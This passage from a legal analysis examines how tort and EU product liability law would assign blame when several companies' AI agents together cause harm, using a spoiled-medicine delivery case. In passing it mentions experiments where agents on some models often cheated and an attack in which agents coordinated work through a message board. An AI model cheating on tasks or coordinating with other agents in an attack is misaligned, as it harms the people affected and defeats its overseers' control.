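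Existing strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, is unlikely to cover the medicine case. It generally requires a highly significant risk that remains even when everyone is careful, and an activity that is not in common use. Ordering medicine and planning courier routes would fail both tests, so a legislature would have to create a new rule.

Opponents can argue that such a rule would discourage useful products. Herbosch lists benefits to people other than the company among the features that set some AI systems apart. If a company earns only a small part of an agent's social value but pays for all of its harm, it may withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. Large companies could also absorb the cost more easily than small builders. There are too few agent cases to tell whether these effects would outweigh the improvement in safety.

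A strict liability rule must also specify who is liable. If it covers only model developers, the patient might sue a company that had nothing to do with the storage note. If it covers builders, A might have to pay even though its agent did nothing unusual. Making all three builders liable would protect the patient best, but the patient would still have to prove causation, and the companies would then argue about their shares. In the medicine case, strict liability is most useful for ensuring that the patient does not bear the loss while the companies argue.

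### Congress and the White House

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This could help the patient, who has no contract with any builder, if "developer" includes companies such as B and C and not only those that train models.

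Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, under which intent is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own.

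The Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a US senator's bill with separate liability tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew of the risk that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

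The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply to the medicine case, because nobody hacked anything. If several companies' agents broke into a system together, prosecutors could apply the developer test to each company. That would work if one company had ignored a known danger, but it would work less well if the agents could hack only in combination. The published accounts of the two proposals describe no special rule for harm that several companies' agents cause together.

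The earlier AI LEAD Act, the Durbin–Hawley bill, defines "developer" more broadly and would probably cover all three builders. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered product. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), an injured person could sue a developer over an unsafe design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, or under strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications. The patient would have a clearer right to sue a builder over its own product, but would still have to show what was wrong with that product.

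The White House prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) explains that the administration has also proposed limiting liability. Its March 2026 policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. That limit would not affect the medicine case, where every use was lawful.

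On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House commitment stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", Roll Call reports. A, B and C could each claim they were meeting that standard when the medicine spoiled.

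## Proving causation when several agents contributed

To hold a careless company liable, the patient must also prove that its carelessness caused the injury. A builder in the medicine case cannot defend itself by showing that the medicine would have survived if one of the others had done better. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained that a harm can have any number of factual causes and that a defendant need not be the only one.

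A factual cause is conduct that made a difference to what happened. A proximate cause, also called a legal cause, is a factual cause connected closely enough with the harm for the law to impose liability. An investigator can cover both by asking four questions about each careless company:

1. Would proper care by this company probably have prevented the harm? If so, its carelessness was a factual cause.
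2. If the harm would have happened anyway, was that only because other contributions were enough to produce it? The company may then still count as a cause.
3. If the evidence cannot show which company caused the harm, does a special rule help the victim?
4. Is this the kind of harm that made the conduct careless, and did anything extraordinary happen in between?

The same questions apply to a defective agent, with a safer design in place of proper care.

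### When every contribution was necessary

The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes Restatements, summaries of US common law that courts often follow. Under its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Conduct can meet the test even if the harm had other causes, whether innocent or careless, known or unknown. Under a Massachusetts jury instruction, *Premises Liability* (2024), the defendant's negligence need not have been the largest or main cause.

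In *Doull*, the test spared a negligent defendant from liability. A nurse practitioner saw Laura Doull three times in spring 2011 for shortness of breath and failed to diagnose blood clots in her lungs. Doull died in 2015. The jury found that the nurse was negligent but had not caused the death, apparently because it believed an expert who said an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

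The family argued that when a harm has several possible causes, jurors should ask whether the negligence was a "substantial" contributing factor. The court rejected this argument and abandoned the test except in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, because it let jurors avoid deciding whether the negligence had made any difference. California courts still tell jurors to look for a "substantial factor", but conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it.

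The right comparison for an AI agent is the agent its builder would have supplied if the builder had taken care. Comparing it with no agent at all does not help, because without the courier's agent the patient might have received no medicine. The stricter reference agents in the replacement test therefore matter most for causation, and each should add only the precaution that the builder carelessly omitted. A clinic's agent that always paid for same-day delivery would have saved the medicine, but that does not make A liable if standard delivery was a reasonable choice.

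Agents also vary from run to run, so the answer may be a probability. A claimant only has to show that care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Courts already reason similarly in toxic substance cases. According to the American Law Institute, courts have generally let a jury find that a substance caused a particular claimant's illness if it more than doubles the rate of that disease.

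A court could treat replays the same way. Suppose the medicine spoils in 90 of 100 replays with B's original agent and in 30 of 100 with an agent that demands an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement never causes spoilage, it prevents 60 of the 90 losses, or 67%, and the patient succeeds on this point. If the medicine still spoiled in 60 replays with the acknowledgement, it would prevent only 30 of the 90 losses, or 33%, and B would probably win.

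### When the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose one company's energy-saving agent and another's maintenance agent each tell the same cold store to switch off at 18:00, and the medicines inside spoil. Either instruction alone would have spoiled them. Each builder can truthfully say that the medicines would have spoiled without its agent's instruction, so under the but-for test neither agent caused the loss.

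Section 27 of the Restatement prevents this result. The Tenth Circuit's *June, et al v. Union Carbide Corporation, et al* (2009) quotes the section's example of two campers who each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Each camper's negligence is a factual cause, because each fire would have been a but-for cause if the other had not been burning. Sebok (2024) explains that the section also covers a careless cause that coincides with an innocent one. The maintenance agent's builder therefore could not escape liability by showing that a storm had also cut the power at 18:00.

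Such cases are rare, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) reported that the American Law Institute was facing calls to drop the theory.

The NESS test, discussed in Wright (2001), is more general. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a group of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the harm, and the group would not have been enough without it.

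| Situation | Example | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contribution was needed | The pharmacy's agent sends a cold product without asking for an acknowledgement, and the courier's agent holds it for a day | Both | Both |
| Each was enough alone | Two agents switch off the same cold store at the same moment | Neither | Both |
| There were more contributions than the harm needed | Five agents each send 33 kg of warm goods to a cold store that can chill 100 kg | None | All five |
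| One did the damage before the other could | The medicine spoils at the pharmacy because of a late collection, and the courier's agent then holds it for another day | Neither | Only the late collection |

The replacement test gives the same result in the last three situations, because replacing one agent never prevents the harm and replacing two does. To tell whether the courier's delay was a cause or came too late to matter, the investigator needs to know when the medicine spoiled. A cheap temperature sensor in the parcel could be more useful for this than another hundred replays.

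In the cold-store example with five agents, the goods weigh 165 kg. Removing any one delivery leaves 132 kg, which is still too much, so no single delivery was necessary. But any four deliveries make a sufficient set, and removing one of those four leaves 99 kg, which the store can chill. Each of the five deliveries is therefore a NESS cause.

If a sixth agent sends 2 kg, that delivery is technically a cause as well, since it and three of the large deliveries total 101 kg, which is over the store's limit. Section 36 of the Restatement excuses such a trivial contribution. However, the Tenth Circuit points out that it does not excuse but-for causes. If only three large deliveries had arrived, the same 2 kg would have put the store over its limit, and section 36 would not protect the company whose agent sent it.

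A claimant still has to prove that the set of causes was sufficient to produce the injury. In *June*, 27 claims over cancer or thyroid disease among people who had lived in a uranium-milling town in Colorado failed for lack of evidence of factual causation. Tort Report's *Court uses new restatement to clarify* (2009) quotes the court's summary, under which a defendant's conduct must be a but-for cause or "a necessary component of a causal set" that would probably have caused the injury without the other causes.

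Causation is harder to analyse when two precautions are missing than when two fires do the damage. For example, if a manufacturer leaves a safety instruction off a label and the user never reads labels, correcting either failure alone would have changed nothing. The same can easily happen with agents from different companies, when one fails to send a temperature field that the other would have ignored. Wright discusses these "over-determined" omissions in a separate section.

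An older version of the rule on sufficient causes refers to forces that are "actively operating", which does not easily describe a data field that nobody sent. But if both companies were careless, letting each avoid liability because of the other's failure would be as unfair as letting both campers escape it, and a court would have good reason to extend the rule. The companies' best reply is that one failure came first, so the other had nothing left to affect.

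### When nobody can tell which company did it

A claimant who cannot show which defendant caused the harm normally loses. Four well-known decisions relax this rule, but each depends on a condition that cases about AI agents often don't meet.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail both fired towards a companion 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. Both men had used the same size of shot, and the trial court could not determine whose pellet had caused the eye injury. The Supreme Court of California held that because both had been careless towards him, each had to prove that he had not caused the injury or pay for all of it.

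The Restatement now allows this shift in the burden of proof if the claimant sues every company whose wrongful conduct created the risk, proves that at least one of them caused the harm and cannot reasonably prove which. Every defendant must have been at fault, so *Summers* does not help if a company that took reasonable care might have caused the harm. This is the obstacle in agent cases, because after an interaction harm the investigator may struggle to find even one careless company.

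Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in 1939 and woke with a shoulder injury that led to paralysis. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured him, had to explain their conduct. At the second trial, the judge found against all the defendants, according to the California Courts of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

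The decision extended *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. The patient in the medicine case could use the reasoning of the Supreme Court of California, because the companies hold the evidence and she does not. The court also held that the number of people involved in an operation does not defeat the claim. But the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, and three carefully built agents can still cause harm when they interact. The court also expressly limited its holding to unusual injuries during medical treatment while the patient was unconscious.

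Judith Sindell's mother took the drug DES to prevent miscarriage while pregnant with her. Sindell alleged that it caused her bladder tumour, but about 200 companies had made DES and she couldn't identify the one that supplied her mother. *Summers* did not apply because the supplier might not have been among the five companies in the appeal. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue anyway if she brought in companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the doses her mother took. On a judgment of $600,000, a company with 30% of the market would owe $180,000.

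Three of the seven judges dissented, partly because a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the claimant's injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. That reasoning requires interchangeable products, which these were because all the companies had used an identical formula.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and use similar algorithms, but acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond DES. Similar algorithms are a weaker basis for it than the identical formula of DES. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while agents running on other models often did. In the medicine case, the three agents did different jobs. Market shares might be useful if hundreds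 of businesses ran copies of one agent with the same settings and nobody could tell which copy had injured someone.

**Asbestos from several employers.** The workers in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (House of Lords, 2002) had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. One of them, Mr Matthews, had spent five or six weeks at one company's pipe factory and several years at another company's cement factory. Both companies admitted exposing him in breach of duty, but science could not show which period of exposure had caused the disease. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims for that reason. The House of Lords reversed that decision and, as Litigation Letter's *Mesothelioma appeals succeed* reports, allowed an employee in this position to recover from both employers because each had wrongfully increased the risk.

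English judges have kept this exception narrow. *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), a House of Lords decision, notes that an attempt to extend similar reasoning to all medical negligence had narrowly failed the year before. The UK Supreme Court later described *Fairchild* as a special rule created because of unusual features of mesothelioma. The exception's main condition is that scientific knowledge is too limited to prove causation. In the medicine case, the complete records would show how the product spoiled, so a claimant who lacks only a log would struggle to rely on the exception.

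### Whether agents that exchange messages act together

Under the doctrine of concert of action, people who carry out a wrongful plan together are all liable for the result, no matter which of them directly caused it. The doctrine also covers someone who knowingly gives substantial help to another's breach of duty. If A, B and C had acted in concert, the patient would not need to prove how much each contributed to the harm.

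Although the agreement can be tacit, nothing in the agents' messages shows a plan to let the medicine spoil or to skip a safety check. When the courier's agent accepted the pharmacy's order, it may well have committed the courier firm to a contract, but that contract was only to deliver a parcel.

Using a common message format is not enough to show that companies acted in concert. The plaintiff in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories argued that drug companies had done so by using the same formula and relying on one another's tests. The Supreme Court of California called this parallel conduct and a common practice in the industry. It warned that treating it as concerted action could make almost any manufacturer liable for a whole industry's defective products. Builders that independently adopt the A2A message format are in much the same position.

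A company can also act in concert by breaching its own duty while substantially helping another to bring about a wrongful result. The definition does not expressly require knowledge, so this is the patient's best argument against B. The argument may add little in practice, because B is already liable under the but-for test if it was careless and that made a difference.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents used their message board to assign work to one another, which does look like a plan. If several companies had built those agents, a court would have to decide whether the agents' plan was also the companies' plan. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two sides' computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority judged what the programs' owner knew by what the programmer knew, because the programs only followed fixed rules.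 That approach gives a victim little help with AI agents, which may send messages that no programmer foresaw. The case that a company acted in concert with the others becomes much stronger once its staff read the messages, understand the plan and leave the agents running.

### Proximate cause and the next company's agent

Under the but-for test, conduct can count as a cause of very distant consequences. The Restatement therefore limits liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. In an example that the Tenth Circuit quotes, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old girl, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because she might shoot someone. The gun was not especially heavy, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

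Suppose the courier's van hits a cyclist while carrying the patient's parcel on Tuesday. If C had built its agent to read notes, the van might have made the trip on Monday and missed the cyclist. C would still not be liable to the cyclist, because ignoring a storage note creates a risk of spoiled goods, not of road accidents.

A company can be liable without foreseeing exactly how the harm would happen, so B cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody could have predicted the deletion of the note. Lior recommends describing the risk in general terms, because companies know that AI systems can pursue unintended goals even if they cannot predict a particular failure. This is sensible, but if the description is as broad as "the AI might do harm", every injury is foreseeable and foreseeability no longer limits liability. "The recipient may miss a storage instruction" is specific enough for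 B to know what to guard against.

B may also argue that the courier's agent broke the chain of causation. An intervening cause is something that happens after the defendant's conduct and helps produce the harm. It ends the defendant's liability only in some cases, typically if it was extraordinary or someone deliberately caused the harm. In *Summers*, the court disapproved an older California decision on this point. That decision had excused a driver who carelessly knocked down a pedestrian, on the ground that another car then ran the pedestrian over.

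Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, gives a different account of why causal chains break. A court traces the causes back from the injury and stops when it reaches causes that can bear full responsibility. On this view, B could escape liability if the courier firm's carelessness was enough to account for the loss. If the courier's agent acted as designed and nobody behind it was careless, no nearer cause can bear the responsibility, so the court continues back to B.

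Abrams's account explains why courts tend to look first at whoever acted last. But it would be a poor reason to excuse B, because B was careless precisely because a recipient might miss the note. A court should hesitate to treat another company's agent as an intervening cause when it does something ordinary, such as combining two routes. The outcome could differ if the courier's agent had sold the parcel to a stranger, or if a dispatcher had read the note and deliberately left the medicine in a hot van.

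### The medicine case with complete logs

The choice of standard delivery was a but-for cause of the injury, but it gives the patient no claim against A unless A was careless.

Whether B was a factual cause depends on which precaution the patient's lawyer says was missing. An extra temperature field might have achieved nothing, since the courier's agent was not set up to read one. A required acknowledgement is a better choice. If B's agent had refused to release the parcel until the courier confirmed cold storage, the patient would have been protected even if the courier never replied, because the medicine would have stayed in the pharmacy's refrigerator while someone telephoned. The patient should still test this by replay, because if the courier's agent automatically confirms everything, the precaution would have failed and B might not be a factual cause.

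If C supplied the software that removed the note as well as the agent, making the two work together would have saved the medicine, so C's carelessness is a but-for cause. The claim is harder if the courier firm wrote that software:

- C can say that an agent able to read notes would have received none.
- The courier firm can say that passing on the note would have been useless, because C's agent acted only on structured fields.

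This is the problem of two missing precautions. If both were careless, the patient can ask the court to treat each failure as sufficient, though C can reasonably argue that the deletion came first. She can avoid this difficulty by relying on a different failure. If C never told the courier firm that its agent ignored notes, and the firm would have refused to carry medicines had it known, the missing warning is a but-for cause by itself. The relevant evidence would be the manual and the firm's own rules on what it carries.

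The patient should have little trouble proving proximate cause against any of these companies, because storage instructions exist to prevent medicine from spoiling and making patients sick.

### The medicine case with C's logs missing

Now suppose C hosted the courier's agent and its servers held the only copies of entries 4 and 5, which have since been deleted. The pharmacy can prove that the order left with the note, and the clinic can prove when the parcel arrived. Nobody can show whether the input software deleted the note, the agent received and ignored it, or a dispatcher overrode the agent.

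Srinivasan warns that proving which agent caused the harm is nearly impossible for a claimant without a record of each handoff. The patient is better placed, for two reasons. Her claim against B hardly depends on the missing entries, because an acknowledgement would have protected her under most of the possible explanations. She can also ask the court to order a replay. If C and the courier firm still have the same versions of their software, an expert can run the pharmacy's copy of the order through it repeatedly and count how often the note disappears. If it disappears 98 times in 100, that would be strong evidence of what happened on the day.

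If the software has changed, the patient could turn to *Summers*. She would have to sue both C and the courier firm, show that each was careless towards her and rule out an innocent explanation. She might prove C's fault from a manual that never mentions the agent's limits, and the firm's fault from its decision to carry medicines without testing how its system handled storage notes. Each would then have to prove that it did not cause the loss. If she can prove fault by only one of them, the burden of proving causation stays with her.

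*Ybarra* could support a demand that both companies explain what happened while they controlled the parcel and its route, but a court would have to extend it well beyond the operating theatre. *Sindell* and *Fairchild* would not help, because the agents were not interchangeable and the gap is in the records rather than in scientific knowledge. The rules on lost evidence may be more useful if C deleted the entries to keep them from the patient. If C deleted them on a normal schedule before anyone knew of the injury, she would probably have to rely on the replay, on *Summers* or on her claim against B.

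## Claiming under the European Union's product liability rules

If the medicine case happened in the European Union, the patient might be able to claim under a new strict liability law written with software in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It expressly addresses products that connect to one another, an issue US courts have had to approach through cases about pumps and asbestos.

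Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that first reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so different laws could govern the pharmacy's agent and the courier's agent. A major update may bring an older agent under the new law, because the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles, treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the update.

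### Agents as products (Article 4)

Article 4 counts software as a product. The directive applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it as an online service, so company C could not avoid it by hosting the courier's agent itself. Companies A, B and C are all manufacturers, as is any business that sells another company's agent under its own name.

A company that develops software for its own use is a manufacturer too. If the courier firm wrote the program that removed the storage note, it could be strictly liable for that program even if it never sold a copy.

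The model inside an agent is a component, so if B built the pharmacy's agent on a defective model, the patient could claim from both B and the model's developer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

### What counts as a defect (Article 7)

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The test depends on what the public at large may expect, so a builder's own specification is not decisive. The court considers all the circumstances, including the "reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" likely to be used with it (Article 7(2)(d)).

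This provision fits the claim against C well. Pharmacies' agents send orders to the courier's agent, and C could foresee that some would put safety instructions in a note. Having tested only with structured orders would be a poor defence.

The provision applies less clearly to B. B could argue that the courier's agent had no effect on the pharmacy's agent, which finished its work before anything went wrong. The patient could reply that the list of circumstances is open-ended and that, according to the recitals, the provision responds to the spread of interconnected products, such as those in a smart home. People would expect an agent that ships refrigerated medicine to work safely with ordinary couriers. The patient's reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the directive is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

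According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. C would therefore gain little from stating in its manual that the agent ignores notes, though such a warning might protect it in the United States. Builders do have some protection, because a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The replacement test shows that stricter agents were possible, but the patient must still persuade the court that people were entitled to expect that strictness.

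### Whether the other agent was within the builder's control (Article 8)

Under Article 8, a manufacturer is liable for its own defective product and for a defective component that it integrated into the product, or connected to it, within its control. A component can be any item or digital service "inter-connected with" a product, and Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* calls this extension beyond built-in parts crucial. The courier's agent could therefore count as a component of the pharmacy's agent, which cannot complete a delivery without a courier.

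Whether B has to pay for a defect in C's agent then depends on control. Under Article 4(5), a connection is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit one. But if it presents another company's service as part of its product, the service is within its control. For example, if a television maker advertises a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website, it is liable for defects in the app alongside the app's maker.

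Applied to the pharmacy's agent, these rules suggest the following answers:

| How the pharmacy's agent came to use C's agent | Within B's control? |
|---|---|
| B sells its agent with delivery through C's agent as a feature | Yes, because B presents C's agent as part of the product |
| B checks couriers' agents and allows connections only to those it approves, including C's | Probably, because B authorised the connection |
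| B recommends C's agent in its manual, and the pharmacy connects it | Probably not, because a recommendation alone is not consent |
| The pharmacy's agent finds C's agent card during the task and connects to it | Probably not, because B only made the connection possible |

If C was a chosen partner, the patient can claim from B for a defect in C's agent even if B's own agent was sound, which helps if C is insolvent or hard to find. She can also argue that the court should judge the two agents together. If B sold ordering and delivery as a single product, the court can ask whether that product kept the medicine cold, and separate test results for each agent matter much less. B is then the assembler that was missing under the US component parts doctrine.

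If C's agent had no prior connection to the pharmacy's agent and the two first interacted at run time, each builder is liable only for its own agent. The patient can still sue C, because C's agent is itself a product, but she must show that this agent was defective. Article 7(2)(d) is then her main way to bring the interaction into the case.

The recitals seem to be written for cases where a person decides to connect two products, as when a homeowner links a thermostat to a voice assistant. They do not fit as well when an agent picks its own courier. The patient could argue that B made the connection through selection software that it designed and perhaps runs on its servers. B would answer that the pharmacy deployed the agent, and that supporting an open standard such as A2A only makes connections technically possible. B's answer fits the text better, but it is weaker if B's software ranked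 the available couriers and chose C's agent.

This rule could discourage builders from vetting partners, since B takes on liability by approving couriers' agents and may avoid it by letting its agent deal with anyone. The definition of a defect creates the opposite incentive, because the public can expect stronger safeguards in an agent that connects to unvetted agents, some of which will foreseeably ignore notes.

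Article 8 also lets the patient claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU. If she cannot identify a liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. But if the courier firm bought its agent online directly from a foreign builder, there may be no importer or distributor.

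### Evidence and the burden of proof (Articles 9 and 10)

Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and tell the defendant to present technical records in an understandable form. The defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling its existing records, which would help when execution logs are long.

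The duty applies only to parties in the case. The courier firm holds the log entry that shows the note was missing, but if it only used other companies' software, it is not a manufacturer and the patient cannot sue it under the directive. She would have to rely on national procedural law to obtain that entry.

Under Article 10 she has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The court makes some presumptions in her favour, which the defendant can rebut:

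- **Defect:** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **Causation:** The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty:** The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot fully prove is at least likely.

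The directive's recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The medicine case involved no malfunction that obvious, since every agent did what its builder intended. The presumption of causation is more promising for the claimant, because spoiled medicine is a typical result of an agent losing storage instructions.

The presumption for excessive difficulty would help most if C's logs were missing and nobody could replay the exchange. The patient would not have to explain how the AI system works, but she would probably have to show that a particular agent was likely to be defective, which is hard if the evidence points equally to three agents. With complete logs, the main dispute would be about how much safety people are entitled to expect from each agent, which presumptions about facts cannot settle.

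Companies expect disputes over these rules. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Defences (Article 11)

B might argue that its agent was safe when sold and became unsafe only when couriers changed their agents. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A builder that can still update its agent will therefore find this defence hard to use.

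A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the company had it, and it rises as knowledge advances for as long as the product remains within the company's control. After Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, C could hardly claim that a lost note was undiscoverable. The defence is more likely to succeed for an interaction that appears only among thousands of agents and that no feasible test would have revealed.

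If C's agent was a component of B's product, C can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from B's design or from B's instructions, such as an instruction to ignore everything outside the structured fields.

### Paying the patient and recovering the money (Articles 12–15)

If B and C are both liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full $600,000 from either. Article 13 prevents B from reducing her claim by showing that the courier firm or another third party also contributed to the harm. Only her own fault, or that of someone for whom she is responsible, can reduce it. These rules limit what companies can gain by blaming one another, but they apply only once the court has found a defect.

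Under Article 14, a company that has paid can pursue the other liable manufacturers under national law. But if C is a small enough software company and B agreed by contract not to seek its money back from C, B bears the cost of a defect in C's component.

Under Article 15, contract terms that limit or exclude liability have no effect against the injured person. Neither a cap in B's contract with the pharmacy nor a disclaimer the patient had accepted would reduce her award.

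### Losses that the directive does not cover

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons (human beings, not companies), although an insurer that takes over a victim's claim can sue. The main categories are personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss, so the clinic that lost a $600,000 research fee because of a late delivery would have no claim.

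ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries to people but does not make it repay lost money.

The patient's claim also fails if the court finds that all three agents were as safe as people were entitled to expect, even when it is clear from the logs that the combination injured her. Article 8 allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who can hold nobody liable.

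### Progress in the member states

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into effect through national laws. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, found that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted twelve more states with drafts and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

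Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but no government bill had followed by 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline.

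If a state is late in adopting the directive into national law, the patient generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts there would apply the existing law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible. She might be able to claim compensation from the state under the EU court's decision in *Francovich* (1991).

States may not generally make the rules stricter or more lenient, but Covington and Reed Smith found several differences in the laws and drafts they surveyed:

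| Rule | Differences as of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defence for undiscoverable defects | Finland excludes it. Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany's draft kept it, except for genetically engineered products. |
| Excessive difficulty of proof | Finland's and Sweden's drafts used looser wording, which could help claimants. |
| Disclosure | Denmark's draft let courts order newly compiled documents. Finland's excluded fines for refusing to comply. |
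| Distributors | Denmark's draft made a distributor liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. |
| Pain and suffering | National law decides whether and how much a victim can recover. |

Reed Smith doubts whether member states may loosen the test for excessive difficulty, because the directive does not expressly allow it. The German draft also put claims over certain medicines under a separate liability law. That should not prevent a claim in the medicine case, because the alleged defect is in the agents.

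### Fault-based claims and the AI Act

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the Council.

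The withdrawal matters most for claims against deployers. Suppose the courier firm used only C's software and carelessly accepted medicines without checking that the agent could handle storage instructions. The firm is not a manufacturer, so national law determines what the patient must prove and what evidence she can obtain. Businesses with purely financial losses also depend on national law. The abandoned proposal would have made it easier to connect fault to the harm, but it would not have helped a victim if every company had been careful.

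Some politicians want to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

The AI Act regulates companies and gives victims no right to compensation, but it can support a claim because it assigns duties to the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that deployers, for example, must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to competent people. If a provider breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective. A deployer's breach could be evidence of fault under national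 law. The three agents in the medicine case are probably not high-risk systems, so the patient would gain little from either rule.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's role. The product liability directive has a similar rule that is not limited to high-risk systems. If the courier firm rebuilt C's agent without C's consent, created a new danger by doing so, and put the agent back into service, the firm would count as the manufacturer of the modified agent. The firm could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed.

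## Dividing the loss among several companies

Once several companies are liable for the patient's $600,000 loss, a court has to decide how much she can collect from each and how the companies then divide the loss among themselves. EU law lets her collect the full amount from any liable manufacturer but leaves the companies' final shares to national law. Yao observes that debate about AI has largely been about whether the user or the company behind the system should bear the whole loss, and has neglected the tools tort law already has for dividing it.

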